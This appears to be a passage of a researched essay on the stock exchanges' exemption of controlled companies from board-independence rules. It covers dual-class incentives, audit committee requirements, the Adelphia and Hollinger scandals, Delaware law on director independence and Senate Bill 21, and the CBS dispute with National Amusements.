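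The SEC received 90 letters about the two exchanges' proposals, but its summary mentions only four commenters who discussed the exemption. The National Venture Capital Association supported it. People's Bank wanted Nasdaq to confirm that companies not using it need make no special disclosure. The International Corporate Governance Network, an investor body, argued that the NYSE's version would disenfranchise minority shareholders. Cascade Investment, which manages Bill Gates's money, wanted the exemption to apply only where the controller had both voting and economic control, arguing that companies with two classes of voting stock were especially open to abuse.

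The SEC approved the rules on November 4, 2003, without answering Cascade. In its order, published in the Federal Register (2003), the Commission explained why it was reasonable to exempt investment companies and foreign companies. It also briefly defended the treatment of limited partnerships and bankrupt companies, but it gave no reason for exempting controlled companies.

Nasdaq gave its reason for the exemption in a guidance note, IM-5615-5. It said that majority shareholders, including parent companies, have the right to select directors and control certain key decisions, such as executive pay, because of their ownership.

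### The argument for the exemption

Neither the exchanges nor the SEC set out the whole case in one place, but the companies' letters, the NYSE's filing and Nasdaq's note supply most of it. It has four premises:

1. Independence rules exist because scattered shareholders cannot watch managers.
2. A majority owner can watch them, and has enough money at stake to do so.
3. Ownership carries the right to choose directors.
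4. Fiduciary duties, disclosure and the share price protect the other shareholders.

If all of this is true, a majority of independent directors restricts the owner and does little for anyone else. The argument is strongest for a subsidiary whose parent owns most of its shares and hires its managers, and much weaker for a founder who runs the company but owns a small part of it.

### Conflicts with managers and conflicts with the controller

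The NYSE's remark about independence from management fits the idea that independent directors exist to monitor managers on behalf of scattered shareholders. But the exchanges and the SEC also wanted these directors to deal with conflicts of interest more generally. FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final Nasdaq Corporate Governance Standards* calls their role in guarding against such conflicts a central premise of Nasdaq's reforms.

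A controlled company can have a serious conflict of interest even if its managers do exactly as the controlling shareholder tells them, because they will carry out a deal that enriches that shareholder at the public shareholders' expense. The NYSE's committee worried about diverging interests when a shareholder held 20%. If anything, that worry is greater when the holding passes 50%, because the other shareholders can no longer outvote that shareholder.

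Requiring a majority of independent directors would be an imperfect remedy at a controlled company, because the controller elects those directors too. But that doesn't mean the company's public shareholders need less protection.

### What a controller has at stake

Suppose managers are wasting $10 million a year, and it would cost a shareholder $1 million to find out and stop them. A shareholder with 0.1% of the company would save $10,000 a year and has no reason to try. An owner with 60% would save $6 million and could dismiss the managers. The claim that a majority owner will watch managers is therefore convincing when the owner is a parent company supervising hired managers.

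The argument for the exemption is less convincing when the controlling owner is also the chief executive. Founders rarely remove themselves from the job, and they may be poor judges of their own work. They also have an incentive to overpay themselves, even when their share of the votes matches their share of the equity. A chief executive who owns 60% of the company receives all of an extra $10 million in pay, before tax, but bears only $6 million of the cost. The exemption still allows such a company to operate without an independent compensation committee.

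A wedge makes the problem worse. Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis modeled its effects in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (2000). A choice between two plans illustrates their reasoning. Plan A is worth 100 to the shareholders as a group. Plan B is worth 80 to them and gives the controller a private benefit worth 5, such as the prestige of running a bigger company.

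A controller who owns a fraction *α* of the company gets 100*α* from plan A and 80*α* + 5 from plan B. Plan B is better for the controller whenever

20*α* < 5, or *α* < 25%

| Controller's stake | Value of plan A to the controller | Value of plan B to the controller | Controller's choice | Private benefit at which the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 45 | A | 10 |
| 42% | 42 | 38.6 | A | 8.4 |
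| 25% | 25 | 25 | Either | 5 |
| 12% | 12 | 14.6 | B | 2.4 |

The controller with 12% gains 2.6 by choosing plan B, and the other shareholders lose 17.6. Musk's stake in SpaceX is about 42%, so a controller with a stake that size would choose plan A here, but would switch to plan B if the private benefit were worth more than 8.4.

The controller needs enough votes to make the choice, but which option is more profitable for them depends on how much of the company they own, not how many votes they hold.

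The general result is that a controller gains from a plan as long as the total value it destroys, per dollar of private benefit, is less than

(1 − *α*) / *α*

Plan B has a total value of 85, including the private benefit, so it destroys 15 to give the controller 5. That ratio of three to one is exactly the limit for an owner with 25%. The limit is one to one at 50%, nine to one at 10% and nineteen to one at 5%. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis were especially concerned about very small stakes because the limit rises faster as the stake shrinks.

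With one vote per share, anyone who holds a majority of the votes also owns a majority of the company, so the other shareholders together own less than the controller does. If a founder holds ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder can keep half the votes with one-eleventh of the company, and the other shareholders together own ten times as much as the founder.

Hired managers with few shares face similar temptations, but shareholders can vote them out or sell the company to a buyer who will replace them. A controller with a small stake has the same weak incentives but is as hard to remove as a majority owner. Some founders would still refuse plan B because they care a great deal about their reputation or think it would be wrong.

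### Choosing directors by right of ownership

One company told the NYSE that an independent majority would force a parent to hand control of its subsidiary to third parties. This was an exaggeration, because the parent could still elect and remove every director under the rule. It would only have to pick most of them from people without disqualifying ties to the company, as it already must for the audit committee.

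A majority-independence rule would still prevent a parent from filling most of a subsidiary's board seats with its own executives, which it may reasonably want to do if it runs the subsidiary as one part of a larger business. An independent nominating committee would restrict the parent further, because independent directors would choose the company's candidates. The parent could vote those candidates down, but this would be an awkward way to run a subsidiary.

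Nasdaq justifies the exemption by ownership but grants it based on voting power. A parent that owns 80% of a company with one class of shares also holds 80% of the votes. But when a founder owns 12% of a company and holds most of the votes, the founder's right to choose the board comes from the charter. That right may still deserve respect because shareholders bought their shares under that charter, but this argument rests on contract rather than ownership.

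Cascade's proposal would have made the rule match Nasdaq's reasoning. If the exemption required more than half of both the votes and the economic value, SpaceX would not qualify, because Musk's economic stake is below half. He could keep his ten-vote shares and still elect every director, but most of the directors would have to be independent under the exchange's test. The proposed restriction was fairly small, and the SEC should at least have explained why it was unnecessary.

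### How well law and price protect the other shareholders

Fiduciary duties protect shareholders most when a controller deals directly with the company, because a Delaware court may then apply the entire fairness standard. A plan that brings the founder prestige or advances a favorite project would usually look like an ordinary business decision and avoid that review. A shareholder who sued would have to show that the founder gained something other shareholders did not, which is hard to do with benefits of this kind.

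Public shareholders may learn from disclosure that the company has chosen plan B, but they can't outvote the founder. If they sell their shares, the price will already reflect the news.

Defenders of the exemption have a stronger argument, based on the share price. Investors who expect plan B will value the whole company at 80 when it goes public. A founder who sells 88% of it receives 70.4, keeps shares worth 9.6 and later gets the private benefit of 5, for a total of 85. A founder who could convincingly promise plan A would have 100. The founder thus bears the whole loss of 15, because the investors paid only what their shares are worth under plan B.

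On this view, a founder who would gain by offering an independent board will do so without being required to. One who doesn't must value control more than the higher share price such a board would bring, and investors who knew the terms and paid less for their shares as a result have no grounds for complaint.

This is a good answer to the charge that dual-class companies trick their first investors. It is weaker for later years, because the founder's stake may shrink. A founder who owns 30% at the IPO prefers plan A, by 30 to 29, so investors might pay the full price. If the stake later falls to 12%, the founder prefers plan B, and shares that investors bought at a valuation of 100 are worth only 80. The stake can shrink even if the founder sells nothing, because the company can pay its staff or buy other businesses with new non-voting shares, which don't reduce the founder's voting power.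 Investors can demand a discount for this risk, but they have to guess how far the stake will fall and when.

The argument from price also applies to companies without a controller, where investors can see who sits on the board and pay less for the shares if they object. The exchanges still required those companies to have a majority of independent directors. If price is not enough protection there, it is hard to see why it should be enough at a company where the public shareholders can't replace the board.

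### The founder's long-term vision

In the example, the founder rejects plan A for selfish reasons. But Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that founders often want control because they believe their strategy will earn unusually high returns and can't prove this to investors, who may lack the information or disagree. Control stops investors from ending the project too early. If the strategy works, all shareholders profit in proportion to their shares.

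Suppose there is also a plan C, which offers the founder no private benefit and which the founder thinks is worth 150 to shareholders, while everyone else thinks it is worth 70. A founder with 12% would choose it over plan A, expecting 18 instead of 12. A board that shared the general opinion would choose plan A. The founder's control earns shareholders an extra 50 if the founder is right and loses them 30 if the others are.

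Tian makes a similar case and complains that critics of dual-class shares ignore the impact of exceptional people. He points to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and to Alphabet's founders, who used their extra votes to fund investments that took a decade to pay off, but he acknowledges that such control has often entrenched failure. These successes show that founder control can work, but a list of famous winners doesn't show how often founders turn out to be right.

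Investors also can't easily tell the plans apart. A founder who wants plan B for its private benefit can call it a long-term vision, and may sincerely believe that it is one. Goshen and Hamdani accept that public shareholders need protection from self-dealing. They would leave business strategy to the controller and use the law to police transactions in which the controller takes more than a proportionate share.

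This argument defends the exemption better than Nasdaq's did, because it applies to founders with small stakes. It fits rules that leave the founder in charge of the board while independent directors check the accounts and review deals with insiders. It does less to justify lifting the requirement for an independent compensation committee, since a founder can pursue a vision without setting their own pay.

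### Control without an end date

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel reply to this kind of defense in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They argue that even if a founder is the best person to lead a company when it goes public, this becomes less likely with time. The business changes, the founder ages, and the shares may pass to heirs with no special talent for running the company. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS into his nineties, amid lawsuits over his mental capacity.

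A founder could give up the extra votes once they did more harm than good, but often has little reason to. Suppose that giving them up would earn the shareholders as a group 20 but end a private benefit worth 5 to the founder. A founder with a 12% stake would receive only 2.4 of the gain and so would refuse, while one with more than 25% would agree. The founders with the smallest stakes, whose control may cost shareholders the most, are therefore the least likely to give it up. Bebchuk and Kastiel conclude that extra votes should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders extend them.

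*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) examines founders who control a company while owning only a small part of it. Many charters allow a controller to sell most of an already modest stake without losing control, so the controller's incentives may become much worse after the IPO.

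## Why the audit committee must still be independent

The exchanges can exempt controlled companies from their own rules, but not from the federal requirement for an independent audit committee. In Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress directed the SEC to bar the exchanges from listing "any security" of a company whose audit committee does not meet the section's requirements, and it made no exception for companies with a controlling shareholder.

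Congress let the SEC exempt particular relationships between a committee member and the company, so controlled companies and their parents asked the SEC for exemptions. The SEC received more than 185 comments before it adopted Rule 10A-3 in April 2003.

### What controlled companies asked for

The broadest request came from News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media group, which controlled the listed company Fox Entertainment. *Summary of Comments* (Minton, 2003), an SEC lawyer's digest of the letters, reports that News Corporation wanted a full or partial exemption for any company whose majority shareholder itself reported to the SEC. It argued that minority shareholders already knew who was in control. It also warned that a parent might struggle to prepare its own accounts if it disagreed with a subsidiary's independent audit committee.

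Other commenters asked for narrower exceptions. The Spanish telephone company Telefónica wanted an exemption for subsidiaries that list their own shares. The New York State Bar Association wanted to let a parent's representatives fill a minority of the seats on a subsidiary's audit committee. The SEC planned to let controlling shareholders of foreign companies have a non-voting observer on the committee, and three commenters, including the NYSE, wanted the same for US companies.

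The SEC refused all these requests. A subsidiary that listed its own shares would have to comply "to protect its own public shareholders." The SEC also declined to consider exemptions case by case because it thought doing so would be inconsistent with the purposes of the Act.

The SEC granted some narrow exceptions. Outside directors may serve at both a parent and its subsidiary. A subsidiary that lists only debt or similar securities may rely on its parent's audit committee if the parent has listed shares of its own and either owns at least half of the subsidiary or includes it in its consolidated accounts. A foreign controller may have an observer on the committee, but the observer may not vote, chair the committee, work as an executive of the company or take fees from it.

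The exception for debt lets the parent company's independent audit committee take the place of the subsidiary's. A founder who controls a company personally has no such committee to offer. The exception would also work badly for a subsidiary with public shareholders, because the parent's committee protects the parent's shareholders, who gain if the parent overcharges the subsidiary.

The SEC's most important concession was to delete the word "designee" from its draft, which had treated any designee of an affiliate as an affiliate too. Commenters had pointed out that a majority shareholder elects every director, so the draft might disqualify the whole board. Some controlled companies might then have been unable to form a lawful audit committee. The SEC still warned that a controller could not get around the rule by appointing an agent who followed its directions. The change lets a controller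 choose every member of the committee, as long as they pass the tests on fees and affiliation and don't act as the controller's agents.

### Who relies on the accounts

The SEC's main argument for independent audit committees was that an auditor whom managers can dismiss may not want to raise concerns. This applies whether or not a company has a controlling shareholder, and more strongly if that shareholder is also the chief executive.

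Another reason not to accept a controller's consent in place of an independent audit committee is that many other people rely on the accounts. A majority shareholder already chooses the board, so exempting the board from independence rules mostly affects how the shareholder uses that power. But public shareholders use the accounts to decide whether to keep their shares, and banks use them to decide whether to lend. Rule 10A-3 covers companies with listed bonds as well as shares, although bondholders don't vote for directors. Similar reasoning could apply to an AI developer's safety tests, which outsiders also rely on.

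The case for the exemption depends on reliable accounts, because its defenders say that disclosure and the share price protect public shareholders. If the accounts hide payments to a founder who takes too much from the company, investors can't pay less for its shares to reflect this, and they can't be said to have accepted the risk.

A majority owner's ability to watch managers does little to replace an independent audit committee. An owner who runs the company can see its internal figures and so has less need of the published ones. If that owner is taking money from the company, they also have a reason to want the published figures to be wrong.

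### Adelphia's hidden debts

Adelphia Communications was one of the largest cable television companies in the United States. Its founder, John Rigas, and his family controlled it through shares that carried ten votes each. They held five of the nine board seats, and Rigas's son Timothy was the chief financial officer.

The family also owned separate cable businesses, which borrowed from banks jointly with Adelphia's subsidiaries. Each borrower was liable for the whole loan, whoever spent the money. The family could therefore draw on credit that Adelphia would have to repay if the family's businesses could not. It used some of this credit to buy Adelphia shares, which helped it keep control as the company issued new stock.

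On March 27, 2002, Adelphia revealed that it was liable for about $2.3 billion of the Rigas family's borrowing, which it had left off its balance sheet. It filed for bankruptcy that June. The SEC sued the company and several family members on July 24, six days before President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury convicted John and Timothy Rigas of fraud in 2004. Adelphia's auditor, Deloitte & Touche, later paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over its audit work.

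The Rigas family, which controlled Adelphia, knew about the debt because they had borrowed the money. The public shareholders and many of the company's creditors did not know about it, and the family's approval of the accounts gave them no assurance. An auditor who answered to independent directors might have pressed harder for disclosure, though independent directors can also miss what a controlling shareholder hides.

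### Hollinger International's management fees

An audit committee of outsiders approved many of the payments that later caused the scandal at Hollinger International, which published newspapers including the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*. Conrad Black, the chief executive, controlled the company through a chain of companies. He owned 65.1% of a private firm, Ravelston, which in 2000 owned 68.6% of a Canadian company, Hollinger Inc. Hollinger Inc. had 37.0% of Hollinger International's equity but 73.3% of the votes, because it held shares with ten votes each. Multiplying the three ownership stakes gives Black an economic interest in Hollinger International of only about 17%.

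These holdings come from Hollinger International's *Report of Investigation* (2004), produced by a special committee of three directors. It is often called the Breeden report after the committee's adviser, former SEC chairman Richard Breeden. The committee concluded that Black, his deputy David Radler and their associates had taken more than $400 million from the company in seven years, equal to 95.2% of its adjusted net income.

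The audit committee consisted of James Thompson, a former governor of Illinois who chaired a large law firm; Richard Burt, a former ambassador to Germany; and Marie-Josée Kravis, an economist. The special committee found no sign that any of them had profited improperly.

Hollinger International paid Ravelston an annual fee for the services of Black and other executives. The fee rose from $8.5 million in 1996 to $40.3 million in 1999, and totaled $218.4 million over the seven years from 1997. The audit committee had to approve it because Black and Radler were on both sides of the deal. According to Hollinger International's report, Thompson met Radler once a year to discuss the fee and largely accepted his assurance that it was as low as possible. The committee did not ask how much of the money went to Black and Radler, or what it would cost to hire managers directly.

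In November 2000 Hollinger International sold about half its business to CanWest, a Canadian media company. Ravelston's fee for 2001 fell by only 19%, to $30.7 million. CanWest had agreed to pay Ravelston $3.9 million a year to manage newspapers of roughly the same total size as those Hollinger International kept. The audit committee knew both figures, but the special committee found no record that anyone asked about the difference.

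### The CanWest payments

CanWest paid $2.1 billion for the newspapers. Black and Radler proposed that $51.8 million of the proceeds go to themselves, two colleagues and Ravelston, mostly in return for promises not to compete with CanWest. Radler falsely told the audit committee that CanWest had insisted on the amounts. On September 11, 2000, the committee approved the payments in a 55-minute meeting, without advice from an independent lawyer or financial expert. Hollinger International had also promised not to compete, and that promise bound its officers while they worked there. According to Hollinger International's report, the committee never asked why they should be paid for it again.

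In May 2001 the company's in-house lawyer, Mark Kipnis, told the committee that it had been "inadvertently" misinformed and that CanWest had not set the amounts. The committee ratified the payments anyway during a 20-minute telephone call.

Black had also agreed to cut the sale price by $39 million in return for CanWest's annual fee to Ravelston. Based on his holdings, he bore about $6.4 million of that cut and was entitled to about $2.5 million of the fee each year, before any costs. His share of the fee would have exceeded his share of the cut in less than three years. Hollinger International's shareholders other than Hollinger Inc. bore about $25 million of the cut and received none of the fee.

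The special committee criticized the audit committee's handling of many smaller deals as well:

| Transaction | What the audit committee heard | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| $32.15 million in payments linked to sales of US newspapers | Nothing | Had no chance to review them |
| $4.4 million in non-compete payments, 2001 | The buyer had asked for them | Ratified them without checking this |
| Sale of the *Mammoth Times* for $1 to a company that Black and Radler controlled, 2001 | There were no other buyers | Ratified the sale without an independent check, although another bidder had offered $1.25 million |
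| Purchase of Franklin Roosevelt's papers, 2001 | The seller valued one collection at $12–14 million | Ratified that purchase in 2003 without an appraisal |

The company later agreed to sell the largest group of Roosevelt's papers for $2.4 million, having paid $8 million for them.

Thompson and Burt rejected the criticism. Thompson said in The New York Sun's *Black Accused of Running a ‘Corporate Kleptocracy’* that the directors had been "repeatedly lied to or kept in the dark." The Department of Justice similarly alleged in 2005 that Ravelston and its agents had hidden some related-party transactions from the audit committee.

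This is a good defense for the $32.15 million, which the audit committee never heard about. It is much weaker for the CanWest payments, because the audit committee approved them again after learning that it had been misled. The special committee agreed that Black's group had deceived the directors, but it blamed the audit committee's failure mostly on that committee's own lack of effort.

A jury convicted Black of fraud and obstruction of justice in 2007 but acquitted him of the charges over the CanWest payments. One fraud conviction and the obstruction conviction survived his appeals, and President Trump pardoned him in 2019.

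### Would the 2003 rules have helped?

Hollinger supports the case for a check on controllers, but it also shows that three outsiders with no financial ties to the controller can fail to provide one. Defenders of the audit committee requirement can reply that these directors served under weaker rules. Rule 10A-3, which most companies did not have to follow until 2004, gave audit committees new powers and duties.

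The confidential complaints channel might have made the most difference. In one case, according to Hollinger International's report, Radler ordered employees to pay him, Black and two others $9.5 million when a sale closed. An employee who found this suspicious could now tell the audit committee anonymously. Giving the committee direct control of the auditor might also have helped. The company's auditor, KPMG, also worked for Ravelston and Hollinger Inc. and never warned the committee about the fees. Rule 10A-3 doesn't ban such an arrangement, but the committee could now choose a different firm.

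The right to hire advisers would probably have made less difference. The special committee concluded that the audit committee could already have hired its own lawyers and compensation consultants but rarely did. It is also unclear whether stricter independence tests would have removed any of the audit committee's three members. A controller can also bypass the audit committee. The SEC alleged that in February 2003 Black put $2.5 million of the company's money into a venture capital fund without the audit committee approval he was required to get.

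The new rules therefore address hidden payments better than they address directors who approve whatever the controller proposes, because Rule 10A-3 does not limit a controller's power to replace directors. The special committee thought the directors had trusted Black and Radler too much, but it also pointed to Black's voting power. Every director knew that Black could replace them, and most saw the company as his.

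The special committee is the best evidence that independent directors can check a controller. The board created it in June 2003, after large outside shareholders had publicly challenged the payments. The committee had its own lawyers and investigators, interviewed more than 60 witnesses, and by fall had discovered the payments that Black's group had hidden from the audit committee. Black agreed in November to give up his executive posts. By August 2004 the committee had recovered more than $42 million, and the company was replacing Ravelston's services for less than $4 million a year.

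Black still controlled most of the votes, but the special committee had protection that an ordinary audit committee lacks. In January 2004 the SEC obtained a court order requiring the company to keep the committee in place. If a change of control or anything else weakened the committee's authority, Breeden would become a court-appointed monitor to protect the shareholders.

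## Independence from the company and independence from the controller

The three outside directors on Hollinger International's audit committee had no financial ties to Conrad Black, but they knew he could replace them. Whether such directors count as independent depends on the test. The exchanges' general test and the stricter one in Rule 10A-3 both concern a director's ties to the company. Delaware judges instead consider whether a director can make a particular decision free from a particular person's influence.

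### A friend of the founder

Suppose a founder who is chief executive and holds 60% of the votes puts a friend on the board. They have known each other for 20 years, vacation together and have invested jointly in a dozen startups. The friend has never worked for the company and owns 1% of its publicly traded shares.

Neither Nasdaq nor the NYSE includes friendship or joint investments in its list of disqualifying ties, as Cooley's comparison shows. The board must also decide, on Nasdaq, whether any relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment and, on the NYSE, whether the director has a material relationship with the company. A strict board might find that the founder's friend is not independent, but the founder elected the directors who make that decision.

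The joint investments could matter if one of the startups does business with the company. Suppose the friend runs a startup that has $5 million in revenue and sells the company $400,000 of software a year. Nasdaq's limit is $200,000 or 5% of the startup's revenue, whichever is more. The limit here is $250,000, so the friend fails Nasdaq's test. The friend would pass the NYSE's test, which sets the limit at $1 million or 2% of revenue, whichever is more.

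Without such sales, the friend can probably join the audit committee too, because the friend takes no fees from the company and a 1% stake is well within Rule 10A-3's safe harbor. But if the two invest through a fund that the founder controls and the friend is its managing member, the friend counts as an affiliate of the company, according to FindLaw's account of the rule.

The founder could even pay the friend $1 million a year for personal consulting, because the money would not come from the company or its subsidiaries.

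### Friendship in the Delaware courts

Delaware's cases on director independence often concern whether a company should sue its founder or chief executive. Shareholders who want to bring such a suit on the company's behalf must usually ask the board first, unless they can show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially.

Martha Stewart held about 94% of the votes at her company, Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia, when a shareholder tried to sue her in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004). The suit concerned the harm the company suffered after she sold shares in ImClone, a drug developer, and came under investigation for insider trading. The shareholder argued that outside directors would not act against Stewart, citing her friendship with one of them, Darla Moore. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a friendship or outside business relationship by itself casts doubt on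 a director's independence only if it is so close that the director would sooner risk their reputation than the relationship. Stewart's power to vote every director off the board did not change the result.

The court in *In re Oracle* (2003) reached the opposite result on subtler ties. Shareholders had accused Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, and three other insiders of trading on inside information. Oracle appointed two new directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate, and they recommended ending the suit. Neither had any financial reason to favor the defendants. But one defendant was a fellow Stanford professor who had taught one of them, another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it millions and was considering giving more. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine, a judge on the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate cases, let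 the suit continue because people also act out of friendship, loyalty and a wish to avoid awkwardness with colleagues.

The results differed in large part because the shareholder in *Beam* had to supply specific facts at the start of the case, while the committee in *Oracle* had to prove its own independence. The defendants later won the *Oracle* case on its merits, so the professors may well have reached the right answer.

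Later rulings took personal ties more seriously, even when shareholders had the burden. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a director of the games company Zynga co-owned a private plane with its controlling founder, Mark Pincus. The Delaware Supreme Court thought that people who share a plane are probably very close, and found reason to doubt the director's independence. The founder's friend in the example, with a dozen joint investments and shared vacations, looks more like this director than like Moore.

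*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. One director, W.J. Rankin, had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer. The family had also led a campaign that raised $450,000 for a college building named after him. The lower court thought Rankin was independent because he had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a vote to sue someone is much more personal. It also let the shareholders proceed with a claim that the directors had made no real effort to oversee food safety.

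### Senate Bill 21

Delaware's legislature changed part of this law on March 25, 2025, through Senate Bill 21. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), observers widely saw the bill as an attempt to win back companies that were considering moving to another state because of recent Delaware rulings.

The new text appears in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. It recognizes three kinds of controlling stockholder:

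1. Someone with a majority of the votes for directors generally, or for directors who together hold a majority of the board's votes.
2. Someone with a right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board.
3. Someone with at least one-third of the votes and managerial authority over the business, if this gives them power equivalent to a majority holder's.

Under the first definition, the trust in the earlier example, which elects four of a company's seven directors, is a controlling stockholder under Delaware law, whatever the exchanges' definition implies. Elon Musk's stake in Tesla in 2018 would have been too small to make him a controlling stockholder, however close he was to the directors.

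In *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (2025), law professor Elizabeth Pollman and Delaware judge Lori Will trace how the courts came to find control at ever smaller stakes as they looked less at share ownership and more at other signs of influence. The one-third floor stops that trend. An essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) objects that the US Supreme Court refused in the 1930s to rule out control below one-third of the votes, because it saw shares as only one source of influence.

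The Act also made it easier for deals with a controller to avoid the entire fairness standard. Most are now safe from a fiduciary claim if a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to negotiate and to refuse, approves them in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by a majority of the votes that disinterested shareholders cast also works. Only a deal that takes the company private needs both, and a deal that meets neither condition can still survive if it is fair. Because two directors can protect a very large transaction, it matters more who counts as disinterested.

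The Act presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the director is not a party to the deal and the board has found that they meet the exchange's independence criteria. If a controller is involved, the board must also apply those criteria as if the controller were the company. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" that show a material interest or relationship. The fact that the controller nominated or elected the director is not by itself evidence that the director is interested.

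Under the second check, the founder's friend would now lose the presumption of independence because the $1 million consulting fee exceeds the exchanges' $120,000 limit on payments. The friendship and the joint investments probably would not remove the presumption unless the board itself thought them serious enough. A court could still find that the friendship would impair the friend's judgment, since the Act defines a material relationship broadly, but the shareholder would need much stronger evidence than before.

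The same Act made that evidence harder to get. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes and directors' independence questionnaires. To see other specific records, such as emails between the founder and the friend, the shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

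The exchanges wrote their criteria mainly to test independence from management. Delaware applied them to conflicts with controllers, giving extra weight to a list that omits the personal ties that mattered in *Oracle* and *Sandys*. The presumption is written for acts and transactions, so its effect on decisions about whether to sue is less clear.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the energy company Clearway, soon challenged the Act. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he had sued over a $117 million purchase of assets from Clearway's controlling stockholder. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's power to do equity and eliminated existing claims. The Act also applies to past transactions, except where a lawsuit was pending or finished by February 17, 2025.

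The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports. The decision was unanimous, and Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* welcomes the certainty it gives companies. The court ruled on whether the legislature could pass the Act and did not have to decide whether directors who pass the exchanges' tests can in fact refuse a controller.

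### How a controller can replace a committee

Whatever the test, a controller who dislikes a committee's decisions can change its members. Return to the founder with 60% of the votes, and suppose the board has seven directors, three of whom form the audit committee. If they resist the founder, Delaware law offers several ways to replace them. A company's charter can block or slow some of these:

| Step | What Delaware law allows by default | What a charter can change |
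|---|---|---|
| Nomination | The founder can propose candidates, and no independent committee has to approve them | It can set qualifications for directors |
| Election | The candidates with the most votes win, so the founder fills every seat | It can give another class of shares its own seats, or adopt cumulative voting |
| Non-renewal | The founder can drop any director at the annual election without a reason | It can stagger terms over up to three years, which delays this |
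| Removal without cause | A majority of the votes can remove any director at any time | It can stagger the terms or require a larger vote |
| Written consent | The founder can act by signing a document, without a meeting or prior notice | It can forbid this |
| Bylaw changes | A majority vote can change the company's internal rules | It can require a larger vote, but cannot take the power away from shareholders |
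| Committee changes | The board creates, fills and dissolves committees | It can fix a committee's powers and membership |

Under cumulative voting, shareholders can put all their votes for the whole board behind a few candidates. With *N* seats to fill, a group can be sure of *k* of them if its share of the votes is more than

*k* / (*N* + 1)

Under cumulative voting, electing three of seven directors takes just over 3/8 of the votes, or 37.5%, so the public's 40% is enough. A majority also cannot remove one of those directors without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director. But the public shareholders would have to agree on the same three candidates, and the founder could still elect the other four directors.

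Staggered terms make directors harder to remove, as well as lengthening their terms. If only a third of the board comes up for election each year, shareholders can remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A founder who wants to drop a particular director without cause must then wait up to three years.

It matters whether a company puts such protections in its charter or its bylaws. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, a founder with a majority of the votes can rewrite the bylaws alone. Under the Code's rules on amendments, a charter amendment must begin with a board resolution, so the founder first needs cooperative directors. Some protections also don't work as bylaws. *Frechter v. Zier* (Zeberkiewicz and Norman, 2017) describes a case in which the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that required a two-thirds vote to remove directors.

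If the charter contains none of these protections, the founder can sign a consent that removes all three members of the audit committee. The four remaining directors can then fill the vacancies with people who pass the exchange's test and Rule 10A-3. Federal disclosure rules may delay this by about 20 days. Unless the charter fixes the board's size, the founder could instead enlarge the board through the bylaws and add friendlier directors. The exchanges' rules stop the founder from abolishing the audit committee or joining it, but they don't protect any particular member. They also don't stop the founder from abolishing or joining a committee that the company keeps voluntarily.

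Controllers do use these powers. In 2019 Eddie Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, opposed a special committee's plan to liquidate its main business. He used written consent to remove two directors who backed the plan and to adopt a bylaw that made liquidation harder to approve. Ruling on the dispute in 2024, the Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses votes to change a company's "status quo" owes duties to the company and its other shareholders, as Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) notes. The judge upheld the intervention because Lampert had reasonable grounds to think liquidation would destroy value, but found his later buyout of the company unfair.

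### CBS and National Amusements

In May 2018, independent directors of the broadcaster CBS tried to take away their controller's voting majority before it could remove them. Shari Redstone controlled CBS through her family's company, National Amusements (NAI), which had about 79.6% of the votes and 10.3% of the economic value. The ruling in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (Bouchard, 2018) describes the dispute. CBS had told investors every year since 2005 that a majority of its board would be independent, even though it was a controlled company.

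Redstone wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which she also controlled. According to the directors' complaint, an earlier attempt had failed because she would not let an independent board run the merged company for five years. On May 13, a special committee of five independent directors decided the merger was bad for CBS's other shareholders. They feared she would replace the board and force the merger through.

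The committee proposed a dividend that would give every shareholder new voting shares in proportion to their ownership. Because most of CBS's stock had no votes, this would cut NAI's share of the votes from about 80% to 17% without changing anyone's economic stake. The dividend would take effect only if the Delaware courts approved it. On May 14 the directors sued and asked the Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from interfering before the board could vote on May 17.

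About an hour before the hearing on May 16, NAI told the court that it had changed CBS's bylaws by written consent. A dividend now needed the support of 90% of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. CBS had 14 directors, so 13 had to agree, and three of the 14 were NAI's.

The next day, Chancellor Andre Bouchard refused the order, although he found that the committee had a plausible claim that Redstone had breached her duties. No court had granted one like it. Under Delaware precedent, a controller had a right to act first to protect its control, and a judge could later undo an improper bylaw, removal or merger. Bouchard acknowledged a tension with other precedents, which suggested that a board might dilute a controller in an extreme case. A board could hardly do so if the controller was entitled to warning and could stop it.

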